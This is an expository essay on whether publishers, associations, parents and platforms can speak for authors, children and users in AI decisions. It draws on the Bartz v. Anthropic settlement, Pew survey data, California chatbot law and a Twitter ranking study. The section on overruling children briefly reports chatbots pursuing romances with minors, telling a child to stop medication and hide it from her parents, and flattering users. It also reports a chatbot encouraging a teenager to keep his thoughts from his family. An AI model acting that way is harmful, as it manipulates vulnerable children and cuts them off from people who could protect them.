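How much inconsistent answers matter depends on the subject. If people have no settled view of how a chatbot should say hello, the developer can choose any greeting without misrepresenting the public. The person who rated sabotaging a reactor both 100 and 0 probably has a view, but may not have understood that "manipulating boron levels" would be dangerous. In that case, the developer should explain the request in plain words and ask again before counting either answer as the public's.

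## Do rights holders speak for authors?

A developer that wants permission to train a model on a book will often deal with the publisher, because many authors give their publisher control of the right to copy their work. The publisher's permission may be all the law requires, but it doesn't show that the author would have agreed.

### Two owners of one book

An author normally owns the copyright in a new book and usually grants a publisher the exclusive right to print and sell it in return for royalties. According to *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, a guide from the Authors Guild, the largest American association of professional writers, the publisher becomes the *legal owner* of the rights it receives. The author, who still earns money from them, is the *beneficial owner*. If the book goes out of print and the rights revert to her, she becomes the legal owner again.

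Publishing contracts differ in which rights they transfer. In *Important Information Regarding Anthropic Copyright Settlement Claim Notices* (2026), the Authors Guild explains that trade publishers, which sell to the general public, typically get a licence for specific uses, and the author keeps all other rights. Educational publishers often take the whole copyright. A novelist can therefore argue that her publisher has no right to license her book for AI training, while a textbook author may have signed that right away before chatbots existed. The Guild has maintained since 2024 that ordinary trade contracts leave training rights with the author.

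A book's two owners, the author and the publisher, partly agree about payment. Suppose a developer pays a sum *F* to use the book and the author's share is *q*. The author receives *qF* and the publisher receives (1 − *q*)*F*. Both want *F* to be large and want to catch anyone who copies the book without paying. But raising *q* moves money from the publisher to the author, so neither can be trusted to speak for the other about *q*.

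An author and her publisher can disagree about whether to license a book for AI training. Say a developer offers $5,000 for a training licence, which they would split equally. The author expects the trained model to cost her $4,000 in future commissions, because clients will use it instead of hiring her. The publisher would sign because it gains $2,500 and loses nothing, but the author would be $1,500 worse off. She would agree only if her share were above 80%. Another author might refuse at any price because she objects to the technology, and a third might ask for no fee because she wants her ideas to spread.

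A publisher has even less reason to represent the author on imitation and attribution. Copyright generally doesn't protect a writer's style, so the publisher has no right in it to sell or enforce, and the author, not the publisher, has to compete with the imitations. An academic whose career depends on citations may care more about whether a chatbot names her than about a fee, while her publisher might settle for a link to its own website.

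### Three authors and 482,460 books

*Bartz v. Anthropic* is the largest test so far of who speaks for authors. It is a class action, a lawsuit in which a few named people sue for everyone in a similar position. Thriller writer Andrea Bartz and nonfiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic for using books without permission. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that downloading pirated copies was not. On 17 July, he ruled that the three writers could represent the others whose books Anthropic had allegedly pirated. According to Publishers Weekly's *Authors v. Anthropic Copyright Piracy Lawsuit Speeds Ahead* (2025), the writers' lawyers alleged that the company had copied about seven million books from two pirate websites.

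The plaintiffs originally asked to represent authors and leave publishers out. Alsup saw a problem with authors who had assigned all their rights to a publisher, so he widened the class to include every owner of the right to reproduce an eligible book. As a result, three authors had to represent the publishing industry too, and one team of lawyers had to act for both sides of the publishing contracts.

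The parties settled in August 2025 for $1.5 billion. When the lawyers brought the deal to Alsup on 8 September, he did not approve it. The lawyers had brought in other firms, some to liaise with publishers and some with authors. They had also set up a working group to advise on the claims process that included the Authors Guild, other writers' groups and the Association of American Publishers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Judge's Memorandum Regarding Petitions for Fees and Costs, and Order* (2025) reproduces what Alsup told the lawyers at the hearing. He was worried that they were working out a deal among publishers to "force down the throat of authors", some of whom might have contracts entitling them to all the money. Justin Nelson, one of the lawyers, replied that they had wanted publishers "in the tent" and that a standard split would make claims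 easier.

Alsup asked for a full account of what the Guild, the publishers' association and the extra firms were doing. A draft notice to the class had named six firms as "The Lawyers Representing You", and the next draft omitted the four he had never appointed. He gave preliminary approval on 25 September.

Alsup was still suspicious in December, when he learned that three of the extra firms wanted $75 million from the authors' and publishers' fund. Anthropic could cancel the deal if too many people left it. Alsup saw a "genuine danger" that the class's lawyers had promised the firms large fees for using their influence with publishers and authors to keep them in the deal, though he made no finding that this had happened. The lawyers had told him that the Guild and the other associations would receive no payment.

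Alsup then retired from active service, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín granted final approval on 20 July 2026. She found no sign of collusion and ruled that the three writers and their lawyers had represented the class adequately. Her decision, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), gives the main figures:

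- Owners had claimed payment for 440,490 of the 482,460 eligible works, or 91.3%.
- There were 350 valid requests to leave the settlement, covering 1,802 works, or about 0.4%.
- The court received 54 objections or comments and overruled every objection.
- The class's lawyers received $101.5 million in fees. They had first asked for $300 million and later for $187.5 million.

Pawlak (2026), in *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court*, counts 53 objections and reports that .03% of works left the settlement. The correct share is about twelve times that.

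Most of the appeals concern lawyers' pay. Cader (2026) reports in *Attorneys In Anthropic Settlement File Appeal Over Fee-Sharing* that the two firms publishers had brought in appealed just before the August deadline. Another firm without a court appointment followed. According to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update*, a class member also appealed on 31 August, after the deadline, objecting to the size of the payments and the exclusion of unregistered books. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, the parties have told the court that the settlement is now in effect, provided no late appeal goes forward. The Guild reported in October that the first payments would go out in the week of 23 November.

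### Dividing the money

The settlement pays the same amount for each book. Writer Beware reproduces a calculation by the novelist Courtney Milan that puts this amount at about $3,127 after fees and expenses. The author's share depends on her contract and on whether anyone registered the book's copyright in time.

| Type of book | Author's share | Author receives |
|---|---|---|
| Self-published, or rights reverted before the piracy | 100% | $3,127 |
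| Trade or university press book under contract | 50% by default | $1,564 |
| Textbook with a 10% royalty, if the publisher's claim succeeds | 10% | $313 |
| Book without a timely copyright registration | Outside the settlement | Nothing |

The equal split follows a common clause in trade contracts about money recovered from copyright infringers. According to Bloomberg Law's *Authors Detail Plan to Split Share of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Deal* (2025), the plaintiffs made it only a default because nobody could review every contract. Either side can claim a different share, and a court-appointed official settles disputes the two sides can't resolve themselves.

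Many authors disliked the default split. Writer Beware points to Bloomsbury, whose 14,087 eligible titles would bring it about $21 million. That figure is large because Bloomsbury publishes many books, and its authors as a group stand to receive the same amount, so it is poor evidence that the split is unfair. The complaint that publishers deserve less than half because they did not write the books is an argument about *q*, and its strength does not depend on how many books Bloomsbury published.

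Textbook authors have a stronger grievance. Their contracts often don't mention infringement awards, and many educational publishers have treated the award as sales income, claiming 90% of it where the author's royalty is 10%. The three writers who represented the class all write for the general public and didn't have this problem. The Textbook and Academic Authors Association did give the lawyers its views, and the result was that educational books got no default split and each author had to argue her own case.

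Some claims were also wrong by accident. Some publishers told the administrator that they had claimed 100% by mistake, and the administrator began correcting the records in September 2026. Other authors believed that their rights had reverted, but their publishers still claimed half. The process could catch these mistakes because authors and publishers file separately. Penguin Random House's *Bartz v. Anthropic Copyright Settlement FAQ for Authors* tells writers that authors and publishers are separate class members and should each file their own claim. If publishers had claimed for both and passed on the author's share, an author might never have learned that they disagreed.

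### What a 91% claims rate shows about consent

The high claims rate is weaker evidence of what authors think than it appears. Martínez-Olguín cited it, along with the small number of people who left the class, in calling the class's response "overwhelmingly favorable". The rate is remarkable for a class action, as Writer Beware mentions estimates that fewer than 10% of eligible people usually take part.

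The 91.3% figure is a share of books, not of authors. A book counts as claimed if any of its owners files. Suppose publishers claimed 80% of books, and authors claimed half of all books regardless of whether their publishers did. Only 10% of books would be unclaimed, so the claim rate would be 90% even though half the authors hadn't filed. These numbers are invented, and the real share of authors who claimed could be much higher, but the court's figure is compatible with about half of authors not filing.

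The claim rate also rose very late. *[Proposed] Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), a draft submitted in March by the class's lawyers, reports claims on 264,809 works, or about 55%, as of 19 March. By the 16 April count, after the 30 March deadline, claims covered another 175,681 works. These totals could fit either thousands of authors putting off the paperwork or a few publishers filing for whole catalogues at once.

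Even if every author had claimed, this would not show that they accepted what Anthropic did, because the company had already copied their books by the time they received the form. An author who would have refused permission at any price, one who would have sold it for $1,000 and one who would have given it away all had the same reason to claim. Authors who did nothing would lose the payment and still give up the right to sue over the copying. The claims rate shows only the predictable fact that people prefer about $1,500 to nothing.

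Leaving the settlement would be stronger evidence of an author's views, but few authors could afford to leave. An author who left had to sue Anthropic herself to get anything. American law allows up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully infringes, but the most common award is $750, which would not cover a lawyer's bill. Some of those who left have shared the cost of suing. PayAuthors' *Anthropic's reply* (2026) describes a case brought by 102 authors, in which the company argues that their claims are too late and that the settlement already covers eight of their works. Another group has agreed to enter mediation with Anthropic by 14 June 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Joint filing* (2026).

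Some people didn't hear about the settlement in time to leave it. The novelist Laura Esquivel, who lives in Mexico and speaks Spanish, learned of it from a friend the day after the deadline. She said there had been no Spanish translation of the notice, and a stroke then delayed her request until the end of March. The court let her and her nephew leave late. It rejected the other late requests, including one from a Beverly Hills lawyer the administrator had written to three times.

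### Authors who could not object

To be in the class, an author or publisher had to own rights in a book with a standard identification number. The book's copyright also had to be registered within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication. These rules left 482,460 works from roughly seven million pirated copies, many of which were duplicates.

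The registration rule's legal purpose was to let the lawyers make one argument for every book, because American law allows courts to award fixed sums without proof of loss only for works registered in time. The rule also limited whose objections the court would consider, since the court struck out those from people outside the class for lack of legal standing. According to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval*, the most substantial objections came from these outsiders.

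The exclusion has a good defence, because the settlement left outsiders with all their claims and they can still sue. But that right is of little use to an author whose book nobody registered, since she would have to prove what the copying cost her. The class's lawyers replied that any author or publisher can register a book, including small presses and foreign ones. Several Italian publishers still objected. An Italian publisher had little reason to register a novel in the United States before anyone thought of suing over AI.

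Publishers were often responsible for registering books. If a publisher promised to register a book and forgot, the author lost the payment, their place in the class and their right to object. The Guild says these authors may be able to sue the publisher for breach of contract. Macmillan, a large publisher, has offered to compensate its authors for the award they missed. Writer Beware quotes a writer who had five pirated books with her first publisher, which registered only two. The publisher will take half the money for those two, and she will receive nothing for the other three.

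### What the settlement left undecided

Several objectors wanted something other than money. They asked for a licensing scheme, for Claude to credit its sources, for Anthropic to delete its models, or for an end to training on scanned books. Authors and publishers are most likely to disagree on these matters. The court ruled that the requests went beyond what the settlement could provide.

*Bartz v. Anthropic* settled a dispute about past copying. It did not address how an AI model should behave, and nobody in the case agreed, for themselves or for anyone else, that a model may imitate a living novelist. Class members gave up claims over how Anthropic acquired and copied their books before 25 August 2025. They kept any claims about Claude's past or future output and about anything else Anthropic does after that date. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, and it stated that it had not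 trained any of its commercially released models on them.

Authors lost only the right to sue over copying that had already happened, in return for money, so the representatives needed less authority to agree to the settlement. Salkin's rule that only an authorised representative may make concessions matters most when the concession can't be undone, and an author who dislikes this deal can still refuse the next one.

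### When publishers license books themselves

Publishers can also sell permission for future training, and then the author's consent matters more. In November 2024, HarperCollins asked some nonfiction authors whether an AI company could train on their older books for three years. The fee was $5,000 per book, half of it for the author, and a book was included only if its author agreed. Six months earlier, Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, had announced a deal with Microsoft without asking authors individually. Academics complained that they had heard about it from the news and could not opt out.

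This difference follows the difference between trade and academic contracts. A publisher that owns the whole copyright doesn't need to ask the author, but one that holds a narrower licence probably does. Authors therefore had the most say where their contracts already protected them, regardless of how they felt about AI.

There is still a good case for letting publishers represent authors, partly because publishers can reach so many of them. More than 170 publishers gave the settlement administrator authors' contact details, which helped it reach over 500,000 possible class members, connected with 99.5% of the eligible works. Writers' associations helped too, but no association has the address of everyone who has published a book.

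Publishers are also useful for enforcement, since a publisher can speak for nearly all its authors on whether pirates should pay. Bloomberg Law's *Authors' Groups Fire Back At Anthropic Request To Delay AI Suit* (2025) quotes the Guild and its allies on authors' and publishers' "long and productive history of cooperation" against piracy. They were answering Anthropic's warning that a class action would break down into disputes over who owned each book, which they called a "red herring". A year later, there were enough of these disputes that the administrator doubled the time allowed for settling them privately, from 30 days to 60. The disputes delayed payment for the books involved but did not prevent the settlement.

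The last advantage is bargaining power. A developer can do without any single book, so an author who holds out for a higher fee will probably get no deal, whereas a publisher with 14,000 titles can withhold something the developer would miss. Dealing with the publisher also saves the developer from negotiating 14,000 contracts. This is a reason to let publishers negotiate the price, and HarperCollins's deal shows that a publisher can do so and still let each author accept or refuse. Requiring authors to opt in shrinks the catalogue on offer, because those who are dead, unreachable or too busy to reply drop out. Authors can also act without publishers, as three did when they brought the case that produced $1.5 billion.

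### Whether associations speak for authors

Authors want different things, and so do their associations, so one association may not represent authors generally, even though it has no share of the publisher's income to protect. On 31 July 2025, Anthropic asked an appeals court to reconsider whether the case could go ahead as a class action. The Authors Guild et al.'s *Brief of the Authors Guild* (2025), filed jointly with associations of thriller, romance and science fiction writers, supported the three plaintiffs. The Authors Alliance et al.'s *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), filed with library associations and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported Anthropic's request. A developer that consulted only the Authors Guild or only the Authors Alliance could report that organisation's position as the view of authors, when the other would have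 told it the opposite.

This split predates chatbots. In 2005, the Authors Guild and several publishers sued Google for scanning millions of library books. The parties later agreed on a settlement that would have let Google sell access to out-of-print books unless the owners objected. Pamela Samuelson, a Berkeley law professor who later co-founded Authors Alliance, wrote to the court on behalf of academic authors, arguing that the Guild did not represent them. Most academics write to be read and cited, and earn little from their books, so many would rather see an old monograph free online than sold through a subscription their own university might struggle to afford. Academics had also probably written a large share of the books Google was scanning, which came from research libraries.

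Judge Denny Chin rejected the settlement in March 2011. He treated the academics' objection as one sign that the negotiators had not adequately represented everyone the deal would bind. His main objection was that authors who said nothing would in effect license Google to use their books in future. About 6,800 class members had opted out. Chin suggested that many of the problems would ease if the settlement covered only owners who opted in.

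Academic authors wanted more access than the Guild would give, while some other objectors wanted less, so no change to the price could have satisfied both. The Guild's error was mainly one of coverage. It may have known well what its own members wanted, but those members were not typical of the people who had written the books. In 2013, an appeals court saw some merit in Google's argument that many authors in the class benefited from the scanning and might oppose the lawsuit brought in their name.

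The lawyers in *Bartz* avoided Google's main mistake, which was to seek a release of authors' future claims. In *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), the Authors Guild notes that the court objected partly to that release in 2011, and that authors keep their future claims this time. An academic who would happily let Claude learn from her monograph lost nothing by the Guild's involvement and may be paid. She would have more reason to complain if the Guild told a developer that authors in general oppose training, because the developer might then leave out her book.

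Governments can hear from authors without choosing between associations. Before publishing its report on copyright and AI in March 2026, the British government ran an open consultation that received about 11,500 responses. People choose whether to reply to such consultations, and campaigns encourage many of them to do so, so the total doesn't show what most authors think. But publishers, associations and individual writers all received the same questions, so readers can compare a publisher's answers with a novelist's.

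## Do parents speak for children?

A child who dislikes the way her parents represent her can't replace them, as an author can replace her publisher. Parents have two roles in law and public debate. They hold authority over their child, so they can accept a chatbot's terms for her, limit her use of it or sue the company on her behalf. Legislators and developers also treat them as witnesses and ask them what children do, want and need.

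Parents both report what their children want and make decisions for them, and these roles interfere with each other. When a father tells a hearing that teenagers need a two-hour limit on chatbot use, he may be passing on what his son told him or stating what he has decided for his son, and listeners can't tell which. His authority may also make him less informed, because a boy whose father can switch off the chatbot has a reason not to tell him how much he uses it.

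### Three gaps between parent and child

A parent may be mistaken about what a child does or what the child wants. A parent may also disagree with the child on purpose, to protect the child, which is not an error. For example, if a legislator asks a mother how many hours a day her 15-year-old should be able to spend with a chatbot, she may name fewer hours than she knows her child wants because she thinks a lower limit is safer.

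| Question | Daughter | Mother | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long does the daughter use it now? | 3 hours | 1 hour | 2 hours, an error |
| What limit would the daughter choose? | 4 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours, an error |
| What limit does the mother recommend? | | 1 hour | 1 hour below her own prediction, on purpose |

The mother recommends three hours less than her daughter wants. Two of those hours come from misjudging her daughter and one from deciding to overrule her. Like the illustrators' association, the mother might not change her recommendation even if someone corrected her.

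The mother's ignorance of her daughter's current use affects her other two answers. If she found out about the three hours, she might predict her daughter's wishes better. She might also be alarmed and recommend half an hour, in which case better information would widen the gap between her answer and her daughter's.

### What parents know about chatbot use

*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports an autumn 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 and one parent of each. Of the teenagers, 64% had used chatbots, while 51% of the parents said their teenager did. Another 18% of parents said their teenager did not, 28% were not sure, and 4% had never heard of chatbots.

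The 13-point gap compares the two totals, not each parent with their own child. It equals the share of families where only the teenager reported the teenager's use, minus the share where only the parent did. If these shares were 20% and 7%, the gap would be 13 points even though parent and child disagreed in 27% of families. Given the totals, the share of families where only the teenager reported use could be anywhere from 13% to 49%.

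The same totals are also possible if every parent who answered "yes" or "no" was correct and the extra users were all children of parents who were unsure or had never heard of chatbots. About four in ten of those parents' teenagers would have to be users, which is plausible. Much of the gap may therefore come from parents who admit they don't know, and legislators can deal with that more easily than with parents who are confidently wrong. Some 42% of the parents said they had never talked to their teenager about chatbots.

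Pew found that 12% of the teenagers had sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot. Among parents, 18% were comfortable with their teenager doing so, 58% were not and 20% were unsure. These figures don't show that parents are more permissive than teenagers, because Pew asked teenagers what they had done and parents what they would accept. A teenager who has never confided in a chatbot may still want the option, and one who has may wish it had refused. Pew didn't ask parents to predict their teenager's view, so their discomfort could reflect any of the three gaps.

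Parents also differ among themselves. In households earning under $30,000 a year, 30% of parents were comfortable with emotional support from a chatbot, compared with 18% in households earning $75,000 or more. Among Black families, 27% of parents were comfortable with it and 21% of teenagers had sought it, compared with 17% and 8% among White families. A panel of mostly White or higher-income parents would therefore understate how many parents accept this use, although those who do are a minority in every group.

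Pew recruited the teenagers through their parents and counted a family only if both the parent and the teenager completed the survey, which happened in 71% of eligible households. This excluded families in which the parent refused permission or the teenager ignored the request, and these families may communicate less. The results also describe only teenagers who live with their parents. For both reasons, the true gap in knowledge could be wider. Pew has answers from both members of each pair, so matching them would show how often individual parents were wrong.

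### What parents notice about wellbeing

For years, health researchers have compared children's answers with their parents' by giving a child a questionnaire about her quality of life and her parent a version about the child. Ellert, Ravens-Sieberer and colleagues (2011) did this with 6,388 young people in Germany in *Determinants of agreement between self-reported and parent-assessed quality of life for children*, so the method works on a national scale. The answers differ so regularly that researchers call this the "proxy problem", according to Sattoe, van Staa and Moll (2012) in *The proxy problem anatomized*.

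Parents and children tend to agree more about what a parent can see. *Health-related quality of life in children with HIV/AIDS* compared scores from 105 parent-child pairs at a clinic in Kathmandu. It used the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when parent and child give identical scores and about 0 when a parent's score is no closer to her own child's than to another child's. The correlation was 0.61 for physical functioning, 0.52 for emotional functioning, 0.19 for social life and 0.17 for school. With so few pairs, the difference between the first two could be due to chance, but parents clearly knew less about what happened away from home. *Health-Related Quality of Life in Children with Acute Leukaemia*, a review, describes agreement as moderate at best and says parents report more problems than children do, especially emotional and psychosocial ones.

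There are exceptions in both directions. *HRQoL in Barth Syndrome*, a small study of children with a rare genetic disease, found good agreement between parents and children on physical, emotional and school functioning. *Factors influencing agreement between child self-report and parent proxy-reports* found almost no agreement between parents and 103 children aged five and a half to eight and a half. Agreement was 0.09 overall and 0.02 even on physical health.

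Inconsistent answers from young children may partly explain the low agreement. If children's answers on two days correlate at only 0.5, the answers of parents who knew their children's true state perfectly would still correlate with the children's at no more than about 0.7, the square root of 0.5. But this noise can't explain agreement as low as 0.09 unless the children were answering almost at random, and the leukaemia review concludes that children as young as five can report reliably when the questionnaire suits their age. Agreement improved with age, reaching 0.23 among the oldest children in the study of 103.

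The direction of parents' errors seems to depend on how worried they are. Parents of children with cancer or Barth syndrome rated their children as worse off than the children rated themselves. Parents in the study of 103 young children rated them as better off, and *Elementary School-Aged Children’s and Parents’ Report of Health-Related Quality of Life* found the same for its younger pupils but not its older ones. In the Barth study, parents with a better quality of life rated their child higher. They may have been projecting, or the child's illness may have affected the whole family.

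None of these studies asked about chatbots, but they suggest that parents report lost sleep more accurately than loneliness, and loneliness matters more to a rule on emotional support. If a hearing attracts mainly worried parents, they may also describe children's lives as worse than the children would, while parents in a general survey may describe them as better.

### Rules that put parents in charge

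Parental consent was part of internet law long before chatbots. American federal law requires online services aimed at children under 13 to get a parent's consent before collecting a child's personal information. Recent products and laws extend parents' control to older children and to how chatbots behave.

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), either the parent or the teenager can propose linking their accounts, and the teenager has to agree. A linked account gets stricter content filters, which only the parent can turn off. When software detects signs of possible self-harm, trained staff review the case and contact the parent if they find signs of acute distress. In 2026, OpenAI added alerts about eating disorders and about accounts it had closed over violent threats. Hemmadi (2026) reports that parents still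 can't read the conversations.

California's Adam's Law goes further from July 2027 by setting defaults that only a parent can change (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026). If no parent has linked an account, the defaults stay in place, so a 17-year-old whose parents are absent or uninterested can't exceed the two-hour daily limit, even for good reasons.

| Rule or product | What a parent controls | What the child controls |
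|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's controls | Filters, quiet hours, voice, memory, image generation, use of chats for training | Whether to link accounts; she can unlink later, but the parent is told |
| Adam's Law | Memory, push notifications, the one-hour session and two-hour daily limits, and whether a child under 16 has access | None of these defaults |
| California's law on addictive social media | Nothing for children under 16 | Nothing |

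A state can also overrule parents, as in the last row. Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the social media law removed an option for parents to consent to features such as autoplay. Lecher quotes Governor Gavin Newsom as saying that parents "can't compete" with the platforms' engineers. On that view, a parent's consent is weak evidence even of what the parent wants, because the parent may just have given up arguing.

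Others would rather strengthen parents' position. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills and recommends transparency, targeted safeguards and better tools for parents instead of bans. But Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, objects that a federal bill prescribing parental controls for teenagers' use of AI would dictate how parents use their authority.

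### Who was heard

In announcing the 2025 controls, OpenAI said it had worked with experts, Common Sense Media and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, among others. It didn't mention consulting teenagers. OpenAI later promised to work with the American Psychological Association to bring together teenagers, families and clinicians, so that the work would not be "based on assumptions". The value of this planned consultation will depend on what teenagers can change.

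In California, Common Sense Media and OpenAI first jointly proposed a ballot measure. They halted it after child-safety and civil society groups criticised its content and the process behind it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). The legislature then took up a bill, whose supporters included a school district, Mothers Against Media Addiction and several children's advocacy groups. Trade associations asked for changes. Adam Raine's mother, Maria, testified in favour, according to the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks (2026).

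The finished law requires companies to involve children in one way. By 2028, and every two years after that, a company must test whether representative samples of children and parents can find and use the safety features in its interface. A girl in the sample could report that the time-limit button is hard to find, but the law doesn't require anyone to ask her whether two hours is the right limit.

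### When the parent is the danger

Most parents who receive an alert will try to help. But if a boy tells a chatbot that he wants to hurt himself because his father beats him, an alert would inform his father, who might punish the boy for talking.

Adam's Law provides for this case. When a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the company must either notify a linked parent or offer the child a direct connection to a crisis line, although Lecher reported that companies must alert parents. The company may notify the parent only if doing so does not risk serious harm to the child, and it must tell the child about the notification. The chatbot may also give children information about abuse and neglect. Under a much blunter earlier draft, as the Assembly committee describes it, a linked parent would have received an alert within 12 hours of any substantial risk of harm, including severe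 emotional harm.

The exception depends on the company knowing about the danger, and a frightened child may not mention it. It also doesn't apply when the company learns that a child has seriously harmed herself. The company must then notify a parent where practicable, even if the home is violent. OpenAI's 2025 announcement mentions no exception for violent homes in its own alerts either.

A 14-year-old who wonders whether he is gay may want to think about it for a year before telling anyone, while even loving parents may want to know sooner. He is safer if they can't read his chats, but if he becomes distressed, an alert to his parents could still start a conversation he isn't ready for. California's law also preserves whatever right parents have under the state's privacy law to request a child's personal information, so they may be able to get the chats even if the company decides not to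 show them.

False alarms make both conflicts more common. OpenAI accepts that it will sometimes alert parents when there is no real danger, and prefers this to staying silent. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 linked teenagers are in acute danger in a given month, and that the software flags nine of them along with 1% of the rest. About 100 of the 109 flagged teenagers would not be in danger. If staff then dismissed nine in ten of the false flags, parents would receive 10 mistaken alerts and nine correct ones. Reaching those nine is worth an awkward evening, which is all a mistaken alert would cause in most homes, but in the boy's home it could lead to a beating.

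Detection may be worse than this example assumes. A researcher quoted by Northeastern Global News doubted that language models could recognise risk beyond a limited set of keywords. Models have improved quickly, so that judgment may be out of date, but Torney and Radesky were still asking in August 2026 how often OpenAI's system fails to send an alert when it should.

### Hearing the child separately

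Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives every child who can form views the right to express them on all matters affecting her. Governments must give those views "due weight" according to her age and maturity, but adults may still decide against her. In court and administrative proceedings, she may speak for herself or through a representative. The United States has signed the convention but never ratified it, so it doesn't bind California or New York.

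Several organisations have consulted children directly about AI. UNICEF held workshops with teenagers in five countries while preparing its guidance on AI for children. In Scotland, the Alan Turing Institute and the Children's Parliament worked with primary-school pupils. These workshops can reveal concerns that adults had not thought of, but they can't show how many children hold a view, because they involve too few children and adults choose them too carefully. Surveys can show this, and children can help write them. Pew, for example, had two teenagers comment on its questionnaire.

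A child also needs some way to get help without going through a parent. Under European data protection law, many online services need a parent's consent to process the data of children under 16, though each country may lower that age to as little as 13. The law's preamble says this consent should not be necessary for preventive or counselling services offered directly to a child. A helpline clearly fits that description, but it is less clear whether a general chatbot does when a child uses it as a counsellor.

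When a parent's interests may clash with a child's, a judge can appoint a *guardian ad litem*, an independent adult who represents the child in that case only. To receive federal child-protection grants, US states must appoint one in every abuse or neglect case that reaches court. The guardian typically interviews the child, the parents and people such as teachers, and then recommends what would be best for the child. This may not be what the child wants, so some courts also appoint a lawyer who follows the child's instructions. Having both separates the child's interests from the child's wishes, which a parent's answer mixes together.

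An independent guardian's work takes weeks for one child, and a company can't repeat it for every alert. OpenAI's reviewers do a small part of that work when they decide whether to contact a parent, but they are employed by the company and see mainly what the child typed. A guardian would be more practical when a company or legislature is drafting a rule, since one person could speak for children whose parents are a danger to them. That guardian would be another proxy, and would have to talk to such children to represent them well.

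### The case for overruling children

A chatbot may influence a child's opinion of the rules that govern it. The Assembly committee's analysis cites a letter from 42 state attorneys general that lists parents' reports of chatbots with adult personas pursuing romances with children and telling them to keep the relationship secret. In another report, a chatbot told a child to stop taking prescribed medication and explained how to hide this from her parents. A child attached to such a chatbot may sincerely oppose any rule that would end the relationship, but the chatbot has partly shaped her view. The committee also cites research in which people came to trust flattering AI more and wanted to keep using it, although it made them less willing to repair their conflicts with others.

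Adults who question children can also influence their answers by asking loaded questions or staying in the room. This is a reason to use neutral wording and let children answer in private, though a weaker one for a 17-year-old than for a seven-year-old.

Children may also misjudge harm that takes years to appear. In Pew's survey, 15% of teenagers expected AI to affect them badly over the next 20 years, while 26% expected it to affect society badly. Some may assume that the harm will happen to other people. But the gap could also arise because more teenagers were unsure about AI's effect on themselves than on society, or because society includes adults whose jobs are at risk. Some teenagers do recognize slow harms. About a third of those who were pessimistic about society cited overreliance on AI or a loss of critical thinking and creativity, which was the most common reason.

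These arguments can justify a parent's deliberate disagreement with a child. They don't excuse the other two gaps, because a mother who thinks her daughter uses a chatbot only for homework can't protect her from what she tells it at night.

A parent is sometimes the only witness left, because a survey of teenage users can't include one who has died. Even a well-designed survey will therefore miss the worst outcomes. The legislators who invited Maria Raine said that ChatGPT had encouraged her son Adam to keep his thoughts from his family. Although Raine could not have told them what most 16-year-olds want from a chatbot, she could describe what happened to Adam, which none of the 16-year-olds in Pew's survey could have done.

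## Do platforms speak for their users?

A *platform* is a company that runs a service where people post, shop or talk to a chatbot. It has to guess the wishes of millions of people it has never met, while a parent has to guess those of one child or a few. It bases its guesses on records of what users do. If it builds its service on another company's AI model, it writes the instructions that the model follows with customers. It may also license users' posts to AI developers, or sue developers that take them without paying.

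A platform can do one of these jobs well and another badly. A forum's operators may know which answers readers find useful but not whether the people who wrote them want a chatbot to learn from their work.

### What people click and what they would endorse

A click is only a measurement, but a company that presents clicks as its users' wishes is acting as their proxy. Social media companies commonly turn clicks into choices like this:

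1. The platform records a signal, such as a reply, a "like" or two minutes spent on a post.
2. Its engineers train a model to predict that signal for posts the user has not yet seen.
3. The service shows the posts with the highest predictions.
4. Users react to what they see, and their reactions become new training data.

People may react to a post because they are glad to have seen it or because it provokes them. Suppose a post's engagement is *v* + *p*, where *v* is its value to the people who see it and *p* is its pull, or how strongly it provokes them. A friend's news with a value of 6 and a pull of 1 scores 7. An insult aimed at the other political party, with a value of 2 and a pull of 7, scores 9, so a feed ranked by engagement puts the insult at the top.

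Ranking by engagement can still be better for users than no ranking. Across many posts, each extra point of engagement changes the expected value by roughly

[var(*v*) + cov(*v*, *p*)] / var(*v* + *p*)

If value and pull are uncorrelated, more engaging posts are also more valuable on average. This relationship reverses only when users value provocative posts much less than others. For example, if the standard deviation of pull is twice that of value, the correlation between them must be below −0.5 for this to happen. The same algorithm could therefore serve a user well on gardening and badly on politics.

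For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also gathered the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

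Overall, users rated the algorithm's tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than those from the chronological feed, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 lower. If ratings followed a bell curve, a tweet picked by the algorithm would be rated higher than one from the chronological feed about 52% of the time, or 45% if both were political. These differences are small. The difference in tone was much larger, with the algorithm's political tweets expressing 0.75 standard deviations more anger.

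Users only slightly preferred the choices of Twitter's algorithm overall, and they did not prefer its choices of political content. But Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the service with the algorithm than without it, and a company relying on that result would have reported that users preferred the algorithm's choices.

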